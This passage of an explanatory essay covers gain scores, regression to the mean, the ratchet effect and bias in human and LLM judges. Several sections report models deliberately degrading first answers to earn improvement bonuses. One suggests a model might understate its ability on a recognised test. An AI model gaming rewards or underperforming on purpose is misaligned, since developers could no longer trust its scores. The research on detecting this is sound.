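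The standard deviation is 2 on each test but 2.8 for the gains. In general, if the errors on two tests are independent and equally large, the error in the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 41 percent larger.

Subtraction also removes most of the real differences between pupils, because a strong pupil is strong on both tests. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for pupils' real levels, 4 for their real gains and 5 for the error on each test. On a single test, real differences make up 100/(100 + 25), or 80 percent, of the variance in scores. For gains, the share is 16/(16 + 50), or 24 percent, so ranking these pupils by their gains would mostly reflect test error.

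The same four pupils show a second problem. The two who started with a 4 gained two points on average, and the two who started with an 8 lost two. This is regression to the mean. A very low score is more likely than other scores to include bad luck, which probably won't repeat. The effect is weaker when pupils' real levels differ, but it doesn't disappear. If the class average is 60 and 80 percent of the variation in scores comes from real differences, pupils who scored 40 have a real level of about 44 on average. They will tend to rise by four points without learning anything, and pupils who scored 80 will tend to fall by four. A remedial course that enrols the lowest scorers will therefore seem to work even if it teaches nothing.

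Value-added scores and growth percentiles partly correct for this, because they compare a low starter with other low starters, who also tend to rise. But they don't adjust for differences in luck among those pupils, so one whose first test badly understated her ability will still seem to have grown a lot. Averaging across a class helps more. With 25 pupils and independent errors, the error in the class's average gain is a fifth of the error in one pupil's gain. A growth score is therefore safer as a measure of a class than as a mark for an individual, unless the teacher has several earlier tests to average.

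AI developers can make the same mistake. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of solving each problem in a set, and a developer gives it eight attempts at each. On about 14 percent of the problems, it will succeed at most twice, and its average success rate on those problems will be 22 percent. If the developer picks out these "hard" problems, trains the model on them and tests it again, a rise to 50 percent would be no evidence that the training worked. Unlike a teacher, the developer can keep a frozen copy of the old model and give it fresh attempts at the same problems. The copy would also score about 50 percent, showing that the training didn't cause the rise.

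### When a good result raises the next target

Learners can influence the score they are measured against if this year's result sets next year's target. A good result then raises the next target, so people may hold back to keep it low. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Macartney (2014), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, gives a simple version based on work by the economist Martin Weitzman. Each year $t$, a worker produces an output $y_t$ and earns a bonus $b$ for every unit above a target, which is a fraction $\alpha$ of last year's output. Producing $y_t$ costs the worker $C(y_t)$ in effort, and money a year later counts for only $\delta$ times as much as money now. The worker maximises

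$$\sum_t \delta^t\,\bigl[\,b\,(y_t - \alpha\,y_{t-1}) - C(y_t)\,\bigr]$$

and so works until the cost of one more unit equals $b(1-\delta\alpha)$. With a fixed target, the worker would continue until it equalled $b$. If the bonus is 100 dollars, $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.95, an extra unit earns 100 dollars this year but costs the equivalent of 76 through next year's higher target. That leaves 24 dollars as a reason to produce it.

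The loss should be smaller in teaching, because what pupils learn this year also helps them next year. If an extra point this year raises next year's target by 0.8 points and next year's score by 0.6, the school loses only 0.2 points against that target. Macartney's full model allows for this, so schools in it have a reason to hold back only to the extent that good teaching raises later targets more than later scores.

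North Carolina introduced such a scheme in the 1996–97 school year. If a school's pupils met growth targets based on their own earlier scores, its principal and all its teachers received a bonus. Some schools ended at grade five, while others continued to grade six or eight. Macartney used this difference to test for a ratchet. Good grade-five results raise a later target. A school that continues to grade eight has to meet that target itself, so it has more reason to hold back than a school that ends at grade five and leaves the target to another school.

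The revised version of the paper (Macartney, 2015; final version 2016) combines three comparisons: between schools that end at different grades, between the years before and after the scheme began, and between grade five and an earlier grade such as grade four. The first comparison alone could reflect differences between the families who use each kind of school. Adding the second removes differences that stay constant over time, and adding the third removes trends that affect both grades in a school equally.

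| Comparison | Advantage in grade-five scores for schools ending at grade five |
|---|---|
| With schools ending at grade eight | 4.7 to 5.9 percent of a standard deviation |
| With schools ending at grade six | 3.9 to 5.6 percent of a standard deviation |

These effects are modest, but Macartney cites research in which teachers account for only 8 to 15 percent of a standard deviation in test scores. Macartney attributes more than half of the effect to teachers' effort and the rest to principals who moved teachers between grades. Macartney inferred effort from scores, since nobody observed how hard the teachers worked. The estimates would be wrong if something else had affected grade five, but not grade four, differently in the two kinds of school at the same time. Macartney checked for several such causes, including later reforms and families changing schools, and rejected them. Macartney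 notes that bonus schemes of this general kind have tended to raise results, so the ratchet probably reduced the scheme's benefit rather than doing harm overall.

In North Carolina, teachers and principals held back, and they could expect to face these targets year after year. Students have a similar incentive whenever a good score raises their next goal, so a ratchet among students is plausible, but Macartney's results do not show that they act on this incentive. Slavin's scheme of points for beating an expected score raised students' goals after good scores. Oickle's trial of it had no group with fixed goals, so it cannot show whether students held back to keep their goals low.

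The baseline in AI training also rises as a model improves, so the same right answer earns a smaller advantage later. By itself, this shouldn't make a model hold back, because each update treats the current baseline as fixed and ignores its own effect on later baselines. A ratchet could appear if one training episode contained several rounds, each with a target based on the round before, and the training program credited early answers with the rewards from later rounds. The optimiser would then face much the same problem as Weitzman's worker.

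### Progress rewards when the start is fixed

Robotics researchers often reward progress because a robot that earns points only for finishing a task may practise for hours without earning any. But the robot may learn to collect progress points instead of finishing. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, and a program estimates its progress on a scale from 0 to 1. On one attempt the robot drops the cup and picks it up again, so the estimates run 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2, 0.7, 1. If the program rewards only the rises, this attempt earns 1.5 points and an attempt without the drop earns 1, so training would favour dropping the cup.

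The solution is to subtract points for every fall. In 1999 the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the general form, called potential-based shaping. At each step, the robot receives an extra reward of

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $\Phi(s_t)$, the potential, is the estimated progress in the robot's situation at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. With $\gamma = 1$, all the intermediate values cancel and the sum is

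$$\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

which is the final level minus the starting level. Both attempts with the cup now earn 1 point.

If the robot can't influence where it starts, subtracting the starting level works like subtracting a baseline and doesn't change how attempts rank. The final level could still distort the goal, for example by making an almost finished task worth nearly as much as a finished one. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard remedy of setting the potential to zero once the task has ended. The last step then cancels all the progress points, and the extra rewards add up to minus the starting level whatever the robot did. The best policy is therefore the same as without the extra rewards, but the robot gets useful feedback along the way.

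In theory, wrong progress estimates don't change which policy is best, because they cancel out, but they can slow learning by rewarding the wrong steps. Many developers train the estimator on successful demonstrations and use elapsed time as a stand-in for progress, but elapsed time keeps increasing even when a cup falls to the floor. Nie and colleagues added recordings in which people and an AI model had marked where progress stalled or reversed. After 30 minutes of training on three precise insertion tasks, real robots with the progress reward succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 23.3 percent for robots rewarded only for finishing.

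### When the learner also produces the start

A language model that answers a question, reviews its answer and then answers again has produced its own starting point. Let $f$ be the score of the first answer and $s$ the score of the final one. If the developer pays for both and adds a bonus of $a$ times the improvement, the total is

$$f + s + a(s-f) = (1-a)\,f + (1+a)\,s$$

If the final score stays the same, raising the first score by one point changes the total by $1-a$. A better start therefore raises the total when the bonus weight $a$ is below 1 and lowers it when $a$ is above 1. In the following invented example, the final score is 0.8 either way.

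| Bonus weight | Total if the first answer scores 0.7 | Total if the first answer scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 2.40 |

If the developer doesn't reward the first answer, any bonus for improvement encourages a bad start. For example, a pupil whose teacher marks only the improvement from draft to final essay could raise their mark by leaving a good paragraph out of the draft and adding it later.

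A bad start will often harm the final answer, an effect the formula leaves out. If each extra point on the first answer raises the final score by $k$ points, it changes the total by $(1-a)+(1+a)k$. With $k = 0.5$, a bad start raises the total only when the bonus weight $a$ is above 3.

In *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026) saw first answers fail in this way. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to draw a box around part of an object in a picture, such as the handle of a mug. The model proposes a box, criticises it and gives a final box. The main score is the area where the model's box and the correct one overlap, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. They rewarded both the first and final boxes and added a bonus for improvement.

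When the bonus was simply the final score minus the first, the first boxes got better for a while and then collapsed towards a score of zero. The researchers prevented this with an outside baseline. Before training, they ran SAM3, a separate image model, on every training question and stored its scores. The model then earned the bonus only for the amount by which its final box beat both its own first box and SAM3's:

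$$\text{bonus} = \max\bigl(0,\; s - \max(f, b)\bigr)$$

where $b$ is SAM3's score. With this rule, the first boxes stayed stable throughout training. The table shows why, for an invented case in which the final box scores 0.8 and SAM3 scores 0.6. The totals include the payments for both boxes.

| Score of first box | Total without outside baseline | Total with outside baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
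| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

With the baseline, a first box worse than SAM3's loses points and earns no extra bonus. Without it, the quality of the first box makes no difference, because the published weights set the bonus at the break-even point of 1. This explains why the reward didn't keep the first boxes good, but not why they got worse. Mehrab and colleagues say that the model learned to give deliberately poor first answers to increase the bonus. But at break-even a poor start earns nothing extra, so random drift or another part of the reward may have contributed.

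The baseline also has limits. When SAM3 found nothing in a picture, its score was zero, so the baseline gave no protection. When SAM3 did better than the model could, the model had no way to earn a bonus. The researchers suggest a fixed number might work instead, but they did not test one.

In the successful version, the model revised its boxes often at first and then almost stopped, because its first boxes had become nearly as good as its final ones. On a test of object parts, the fully trained model's average overlap score was 75.56 out of 100, compared with 75.40 when it was asked for only one answer. A shrinking gain from revision can therefore be a good sign, but a developer who watched only the improvement bonus would miss it.

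### Crediting each answer separately

A much larger bonus can be safe if it never applies to the first answer. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini models to correct their own mathematics and code without being told whether the first attempt was right. Their method, SCoRe, used a bonus weight of 10. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6 percent of a set of mathematics problems at the first attempt but only 41.4 percent at the second, because it made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

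When the researchers rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not widen. The model had learned to give its best answer straight away and then repeat it. On the training problems, this gets the same reward as a successful correction, but it does not teach the model to find mistakes.

SCoRe tries to prevent this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and holds the first one in place, with a penalty for any change from the original model's first answers. The model can then earn more only by getting better at second attempts. The second stage rewards both attempts for being right and adds the progress bonus to the second. The rewards in that stage, leaving out a small penalty for moving away from the original model, are:

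| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for first attempt | Reward for second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

A wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11 points in total, while two right answers earn only 2. If the training program credited the total to both attempts, it would strongly favour starting with a wrong answer. But Kumar and colleagues credited each attempt only with its own reward, so a wrong first attempt earns 0 and a right one earns 1. By the time the model writes its second attempt, the first score is a fixed starting point, as in potential-based shaping. A right second attempt then earns 11 points more than a wrong one, whether the first was right or wrong. The bonus therefore makes the second attempt matter more without rewarding a wrong first attempt. As with confessions,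 though, training on one output can still affect the other indirectly.

After training, the model solved 60.0 percent of the problems at the first attempt and 64.4 percent at the second. Without the progress bonus, it solved 62.6 percent at the second attempt, and without the first stage, 61.4 percent. On a programming test, another Gemini model scored 52.4 percent at the first attempt and 64.6 percent at the second. Its first-attempt score was slightly lower than before training, when it was 53.7 percent.

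Kumar and colleagues also tried crediting the first attempt with 80 percent of the second attempt's reward, using a bonus weight of 1. The model again stopped correcting itself, but the researchers do not report that it spoiled its first answers. This fits the formula, under which each extra point on the first attempt still raised that attempt's total reward by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. With a bonus weight of 10, each extra point would have lowered the total by 7.

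Later attempts to use SCoRe had mixed results. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, tried it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the penalty on the first attempt made training collapse until the reward fell to zero. They attribute this to small models' tendency to copy their first answer. When this model's second answer was wrong, it was almost identical to the first in 93 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for Gemini. A penalty that kept the first answer from changing therefore kept the second from changing too. Training did not collapse when the researchers first taught the model to write a different second answer.

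Cho and colleagues then designed a reward of their own, which credits one total to both attempts:

$$R = (s - f) + \gamma f$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on the first score. With $\gamma = 0$, the reward depends only on improvement, and first answers got worse, as expected. With $\gamma = 1$, it depends only on the final answer, and the model did not learn to correct itself. The chosen value, 0.5, still subtracts half of the first score from the total. Yet the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt rose from 9.0 to 45.0 percent, and the second attempt reached 54.2 percent.

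The simple formula would have predicted worse first answers. Copying is a likely reason it failed. If most of a good first answer survives into the final one, a better start raises $s$ by more than the half-point deducted for it. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the 9.0 percent came from a version the researchers had prepared for reinforcement learning. The original model had solved 43.8 percent when given three worked examples.

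More recently, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, rebuilt SCoRe with the same bonus weight of 10 and rewards credited separately to each attempt, and found no collapse in larger models. Averaged over nine tests, first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3 to 55.3 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0 to 32.9 percent for Gemma-2 9B, although the Gemma results varied widely between training runs. This supports the view that a large progress bonus need not damage the first answer if the training program does not credit the bonus to that answer. But Abbasloo and Cheng also say that models trained with their own code had at times degraded the first answer to leave something to correct, so they think every experiment has to check for this.

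### Protecting the starting score

The safest starting score is one the learner can't change. For a model, this could be an outside system's score, as in the visual experiment, or the score of a frozen earlier version on the same tasks. A frozen version is easy to keep and needs no second system. If the developer always subtracts its full score, even when the result is negative, that score acts as a baseline and does not change what training favours. The growth score is useful for reporting progress but adds no incentive to improve.

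Schools can measure growth from results that predate the growth scheme, or average several earlier tests so that one bad day matters less. They can also set a target once and keep it for a few years, which weakens the ratchet effect but makes the target less accurate as pupils change. Macartney suggests making targets easier, though this weakens incentives in the current year. No choice of target helps if the original measurement was wrong. A model that can recognise an ability test might understate its ability there, which would make its later progress look larger than it was.

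When the learner has to produce its own first attempt, the developer should reward a good one and keep the bonus for improvement smaller than that reward. Abbasloo and Cheng's method shows how this can work. Their model answers a question, writes an argument against its answer, judges the argument and answers again. A right first answer earns 1 point, and a right final answer normally earns another. If both the first answer and the argument's answer were wrong, a right final answer earns 2. A model that starts wrong can therefore earn as much as one that was right throughout, but never more, and it risks never finding the right answer. First-answer accuracy rose for both models.

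If the bonus has to be larger, the training program should credit it only to the later answer, as SCoRe does. This works only when the program can separate the two answers, and Cho and colleagues' results suggest that small models may need other training first.

Whatever the design, first scores, final scores and gains need separate records, because the same gain can have very different causes.

| What the scores show | Likely cause | How to check |
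|---|---|---|
| First scores fall while final scores hold steady | A poor start earns more, or costs nothing | Ask for a single answer, with no second chance, and see whether it beats the usual first answer |
| First and final answers are nearly always the same | The learner has stopped revising, or its first answers leave little to improve | Count how many wrong first answers it corrects |
| Low starters rise and high starters fall by similar amounts | Regression to the mean | Retest a similar group that had no extra teaching, or a frozen copy of the model |
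| Results are better when they set no later target | The ratchet effect | Compare learners or schools that will face the next target with those that will not |

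## Checking whether the evaluator's expectations change the score

Whatever evaluators choose to score, and whatever they compare it with, their beliefs about the author can affect the score. This expectation bias is hard to spot in ordinary marks, because a pupil who gets a high mark from an admiring teacher may simply have written a good paper. To isolate the bias, a researcher has to hold the work constant and vary what the evaluator believes about its author.

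### The same essay under two names

The most direct method is to give markers copies of the same essay under different names. When Maresa Sprietsma (2013) did this with German and Turkish names, primary school teachers in Germany gave lower marks on average to essays with a Turkish name. Sprietsma assigned the names at random, so differences in the children's writing cannot explain the gap. Experiments like this usually find some bias against minority students, but Reyn van Ewijk (2011) found no sign that teachers marked the same work differently for minority and majority pupils.

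The markers in these experiments had never met the children. A pupil's own teacher has months of impressions, which might make a name matter less but could also create stronger expectations about that child.

### Pupils' own teachers and anonymous examiners

Researchers study teachers who know their pupils by comparing the teachers' marks with those of examiners who don't know the pupils. *Do gender stereotypes reduce girls' or boys' human capital outcomes?* (Lavy, 2008) uses Israel's school-leaving exams, where each student takes two exams in a subject. The student's own teacher marks the first. One to three weeks later, the student takes a state exam with the same format and questions from the same bank, and two outside examiners mark it without seeing the student's name. The final result is the average of the two exam scores.

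Lavy compared the gap between teachers' and anonymous examiners' marks for boys with the same gap for girls. Suppose boys average 70 from their teachers and 72 from the anonymous examiners, while girls average 77 and 76. The boys' marks are 2 points lower when the teacher knows who they are and the girls' are 1 point higher, so the estimated bias is 3 points against boys. If one exam is harder for everybody, both gaps change equally, so the estimate stays the same.

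Teachers' marks were biased against boys in all nine subjects, by 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations, although Lavy had expected a bias against girls. Girls did better than boys on the anonymous exams in every subject except English, and their average lead was roughly twice as large in the teachers' marks.

The comparison was between two exams, not two markings of the same script, so boys might, for example, have done more of their revision in the last weeks. Lavy checked this with a second English exam, held four months after the school one, and got almost identical estimates. The gap also varied with the teacher's sex, age and experience, which suggests that it came from the teachers rather than the students. But the data did not record classroom behaviour, and a teacher who takes marks off a disruptive boy may still judge his ability accurately.

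Since 1996, the Israeli education ministry has compared each school's marks with the state marks, and it can take away a school's right to submit marks if large gaps keep recurring. A check on a school's overall gap could still miss gender bias, because a school that marks boys down and girls up by the same amount may have no overall gap.

*Test Scores, Subjective Assessment, and Stereotyping of Ethnic Minorities* (Burgess and Greaves, 2013) compared teachers' assessments of pupils in England with the pupils' scores on externally marked tests. Relative to white pupils, teachers under-assessed some ethnic groups and over-assessed others. Burgess and Greaves propose that teachers rely on their local experience of earlier pupils from the same group. If so, the bias depends on how that group has performed in the area and need not come from hostility.

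A weaker method, which doesn't require anonymous marking of the same course, is to compare how well teachers' expectations predict their own marks and standardised test scores. In *Teacher Expectations II* (1992), Lee Jussim and Jacquelynne Eccles studied 98 teachers and 1,731 students in sixth-grade mathematics, and found that teachers' expectations predicted the marks they later gave better than they predicted test scores. An expectation that is accurate, or that has changed how much a student learns, should predict both. Expectation bias can affect only the teacher's own marks, so it could explain the difference. But teachers' marks often count homework and effort as well, which could also explain it, so the difference is better treated as an upper limit on the bias than as a measurement of it.

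### When prior knowledge makes a mark more accurate

A single test is noisy, and a teacher who has taught a pupil all year knows things the test does not measure. According to Jussim, teachers' expectations predict achievement mainly because they are accurate, so ignoring them discards good evidence.

Suppose the aim is to estimate a pupil's true level from a test score and a teacher's prediction whose errors are unrelated. The most accurate weighted average is

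$$\text{estimate} = (1-w)\times\text{test score} + w\times\text{expected score}, \qquad w=\frac{\sigma_{\text{test}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{test}}^2+\sigma_{\text{teacher}}^2}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{teacher}}$ are the standard deviations of the errors in the test and in the teacher's prediction. If these are 6 and 8 points, then $w$ is 36/100, or 0.36. A pupil whom the teacher expected to score 80, and who scores 60, gets an estimate of 0.64 × 60 + 0.36 × 80 = 67.2. The standard deviation of the error falls to 4.8 points, which is better than either source alone.

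Swedish teachers seem to have done something like this. Rebecca Diamond and Petra Persson (2016), in *The Long-Term Consequences of Teacher Discretion in Grading of High-Stakes Tests*, studied the national mathematics tests that pupils take in their last year before high school. Teachers in the pupils' own schools marked them. Far more pupils scored just above the grade boundaries than a smooth spread of scores would produce, so teachers must have been lifting some of them over the line. The pupils they lifted tended to be those who had had a bad test day. Diamond and Persson found no sign that teachers favoured either sex, or pupils of native or immigrant background. (The higher grade also helped pupils later on, but that is an effect on the learner, not on the accuracy of the score.)

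This is the strongest argument for discretion, because the teachers were correcting errors in the test rather than adding prejudice. But they corrected only some errors. The formula lowers lucky scores as well as raising unlucky ones, whereas these teachers raised marks near a boundary. A pupil who lost twenty points on a bad day and ended up far from any boundary had less chance of a correction.

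When the expectation comes from a group's average, the formula also gives different results for equally good papers. Suppose two pupils both score 70, one from a group that averages 60 and the other from a group that averages 80. With the same weight of 0.36, their estimates are 66.4 and 73.6. These may be the best available predictions if the averages are right and the teacher knows nothing else about the pupils. However, the first pupil loses marks because of how other people did. A school might accept this when predicting future results, but it shouldn't when marking the paper.

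During training, an AI's reward is normally a mark for one answer, so the case for letting expectations influence it is even weaker. When a judge can't check an answer, the author's record can be useful evidence, since a specialist is more likely than a stranger to be right about a rare disease. But in group-relative training, all the attempts come from the same model, so its record can't help the judge tell which attempt is best.

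### What labels do to AI judges

The experiment with names on essays is easier to run with AI judges, because a researcher can give one judge the same text many times and change only the label. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better text in 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A sentence in the prompt attributed each text to a human, a human expert, a large language model (LLM) or an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the labels.

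When the first story had the human label and the second had the LLM label, GPT-4o chose the first story 78 percent of the time. With the labels swapped, it chose the same story 62 percent of the time. The stories stayed in the same order, so a preference for the first story cannot explain the shift of 16 percentage points.

The researchers conclude that judges rank authors in the order expert, human, LLM, unknown, but the evidence for placing experts above humans is weak. They tested the expert label only with GPT-4o, only on factual questions and only against an unknown source. In that test, the expert label produced a shift of 18 points, compared with 7 for the human label, but no judge compared an expert directly with an ordinary human. Several of the other shifts are only 3 to 5 points, or a handful of verdicts in 100 pairs.

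More evidence supports the preference for human over AI authors, at least among older models. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with six judges. The table shows the results for stories.

| Judge | Shift towards the text labelled human (percentage points) | Explanations that mention the source label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 0% |
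| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 0% |

Labels generally affected judgments of stories more than judgments of factual answers, where a judge has more to check. GPT-4o shifted towards the human label by only 6 points on factual questions. Labels describing one author as educated and the other as uneducated had a much larger effect, shifting Qwen3's choice of story by 74 points. Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity made little consistent difference.

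The last column of the table shows that the judges' explanations almost never cited the source label as a factor. In the 2025 study, no explanation mentioned a label, and the reasons given were qualities such as clarity and completeness. Explanations could also suggest that a label mattered when it had little effect. On factual questions, 46 percent of Qwen3's explanations mentioned the ethnicity label, although swapping that label hardly changed its verdicts. Reading a judge's explanations is therefore a poor way to find out whether it is biased.

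### Newer judges and the word "own"

Model names and human authorship have reputations, and a model's prose has a recognisable style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in August 2026 to remove the effects of both reputation and style. They gave ten recent models a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of characters, settings, events and styles. Each model chose 20 that would make a good story, and repeated this 30 times. The models wrote no text, so every selection came from the same sentences.

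The ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence, without knowing who had made them. For each judge, the researchers picked 40 pairs of selections that it had given similar ratings, each pairing one of its own with one by another model. The judge then rated each selection twice more, once labelled as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

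The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points, or about 7 percent of the distance from 1 to 7. The score changed by only 0.02 points depending on who had really made the selection, no more than chance would produce. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled "own". Compared with the unlabelled scores, six judges scored "own" selections higher and the other selections lower. Claude Opus 4.7 scored "own" selections 0.28 points higher and the other selections about the same, while GPT-5.5 scored the other selections 0.34 points lower and did not change its scores for "own" selections.

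The researchers repeated the test with research proposals that another model had rewritten in one style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Plain favouritism should have raised all three, so the pattern looks more like a set of beliefs about what the judge's own proposals are usually like, though the experiment can't confirm that.

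An October 2026 study seems at first to disagree. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, attributed the worse of two answers to a famous recent model and the better one to an old, weak model. None of the five LLM judges from 2026 showed a bias, which the researchers defined as wrongly changing at least 5 verdicts in 100 beyond those that change when a judge gets the same prompt twice. Three of eight typed decision models did. (These are cheaper judges that return a probability for each option instead of writing text.)

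The two results are compatible. Lukassen and colleagues told their judges to ignore the assistants' names and asked only which answer was better, while Chae and colleagues asked for scores on tasks with no right answer. A label that adds 0.4 points to a score will not change a verdict between answers that are two points apart. So doing well on pairwise comparisons does not show that a judge's scores are safe to use as rewards. Lukassen and colleagues give the same warning about cues in general. On about a fifth of prompts, cues such as a fake citation or a claim that most people prefer one answer moved the typical decision model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict.

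### Letting the judge reason first

The two studies by Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the verdict before the reason, so the explanation had little chance to improve the decision. Many judges now reason before they decide. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared judging with and without reasoning first in a small model, Qwen3 4B. The researchers added sentences naming one of the assistants as Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert, and measured how often the verdict stayed the same.

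| Type of task | Same verdict without reasoning | Same verdict with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Difficult chat | 85.7% | 83.7% |
| Safety | 94.9% | 95.7% |
| Mathematics, code and similar reasoning | 86.5% | 96.6% |
| Average | 91.2% | 93.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the last type of task, where a judge that works through the problem can find out which answer is right and has less need to guess from who wrote each one. Reasoning did not help on chat tasks. Some verdicts would have changed if the model had judged the same prompt again, so part of the gain may come from more consistent judging in general rather than from resistance to labels.

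Chae and colleagues set reasoning effort to high for every judge that allowed it and still found a shift under the "own" label. Reasoning is worth using when the judge can check the answer, but it doesn't replace leaving the label out.

### When the group average removes the bias

Suppose an evaluator's score is 70 percent the quality of the answer and 30 percent what the evaluator expected of its author:

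$$\text{score} = 0.7\,q + 0.3\,e$$

If an evaluator's score is 0.7 times an answer's quality plus 0.3 times the quality the evaluator expected, two answers of quality 0.6 with expectations of 0.9 and 0.5 score 0.69 and 0.57. On a leaderboard that ranks models by such scores, the more famous model would score 0.12 higher because of its name.

In group-relative training, the same bias may do no harm. If every attempt in a group has the same expectation, the group's average score is $0.7\,\bar q + 0.3\,e$, and subtracting it leaves

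$$\text{advantage} = 0.7\,(q - \bar q)$$

The expectation has gone. The factor of 0.7 shrinks every advantage equally, and disappears too if the program divides by the standard deviation.

Using a pass mark makes the evaluator's expectation affect the advantages again. In the next table, a group has three attempts, and the evaluator expects either 0.9 or 0.5 of all of them. The last two columns show the advantages if the developer first converts scores of 0.6 or above to 1 (a pass) and lower scores to 0 (a fail).

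| Attempt | Quality | Advantage, expectation 0.9 | Advantage, expectation 0.5 | With pass mark, expectation 0.9 | With pass mark, expectation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.33 | +0.67 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.67 | −0.33 |

Without the pass mark, the expectation makes no difference. With it, attempt B passes or fails depending on the model's reputation, so training encourages the answer in one case and discourages it in the other. A maximum score can cause a similar problem, because a generous evaluator may give several attempts the maximum and erase the differences between them. The expectation also fails to cancel if it changes how the evaluator reads the work. For example, an evaluator who gives the benefit of the doubt only on ambiguous steps will add different amounts to different attempts.

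The bias is most damaging when expectations differ within a group. If the two answers of quality 0.6 are in the same group, their advantages are +0.06 and −0.06. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into +1 and −1, exactly as if one answer had been right and the other wrong. A worse answer can even score higher than a better one. For example, an answer of quality 0.5 with an expectation of 0.9 scores 0.62 and beats an answer of quality 0.6 with an expectation of 0.5. With these two expectations, the favoured answer scores higher unless its quality is at least about 0.17 lower.

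One model's attempts will not normally have different labels, but the model can write something that works like a label. Suppose a few attempts at a medical question begin with "As a specialist in this field", and the judge expects them to be better and scores them higher. Training will reinforce the phrase, and soon most answers may contain it. The same could happen with a style that the judge associates with good authors. The label experiments did not test this; it is an inference from their results and the arithmetic of the update. It suggests that a bias towards certain authors is a bigger problem in training than in a one-off evaluation, because the model can learn to resemble those authors.

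### How to audit an evaluator

A developer can measure expectation bias before using a judge's scores, and a school can do much the same with old scripts. The audit has four steps.

1. **Remove identity.** Collect a fixed set of answers, including some close to the pass mark. Delete names, model names and anything the author says about itself. Score every answer twice without a label, to find out how much the scores vary by themselves.
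2. **Swap labels.** Score the same answers again under each label of interest, in separate sessions, so that the evaluator cannot compare its scores. With human markers, give each version to a different person.
3. **Measure the shift.** For each answer, subtract the score under one label from the score under the other, and average the differences. Count separately how many answers cross the pass mark.
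4. **Test the style.** Find out whether anyone can still tell who wrote the unlabelled answers.

The second step should include a label that ought not to matter. Lukassen and colleagues added notes that gave an assistant an identity, such as female or refugee, and used "software engineer" as a control. The control changed about as many verdicts as the identities did, so the effect came from adding a note and not from the groups it named. They also recommend putting each label on both the better and the worse answer. If a judge distrusts a label that appears only on the worse answer, the bias will look like good judgement.

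To illustrate the third step with invented numbers, suppose 100 answers average 0.66 under an "expert" label and 0.60 under a "student" label. If the differences between each answer's two scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average difference is 0.2/√100 = 0.02, and the shift of 0.06 is three times that. Suppose also that swapping the labels changes 11 pass-or-fail decisions, while scoring the same unlabelled answers twice changes 4. About 7 of the 11 changes are then due to the label. Biases in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, as they would for the research proposals if a developer looked only at the overall score, so it is worth calculating the shift for each criterion and each judge. Subtracting an average shift from the scores is risky for the same reason, and leaving the label out is simpler.

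The fourth step is necessary because deleting a name does not make work anonymous. A teacher may recognise a pupil's handwriting or favourite topic. Chae and colleagues found that a simple program could identify which of the ten models had made a selection in 50.7 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent by chance, even though the models had only chosen sentences from a shared list. The writer of ordinary prose is probably easier to identify.

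However, a recognisable style doesn't necessarily affect the evaluator's scores. In the same experiment, judges showed no reliable preference for their own unlabelled selections after the researchers adjusted for the selections' quality and each judge's strictness. A developer who finds that style reveals the author can have another model rewrite all the answers in one style, as Chae and colleagues did with the proposals, and then have the judge score them again. If one author's scores fall much more than the others', the judge may have been rewarding that author's style. The rewriting may also have made those answers worse, so someone who doesn't know who wrote them should compare a sample of the originals with the new versions.

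## Using feedback from people who judge against what they expect

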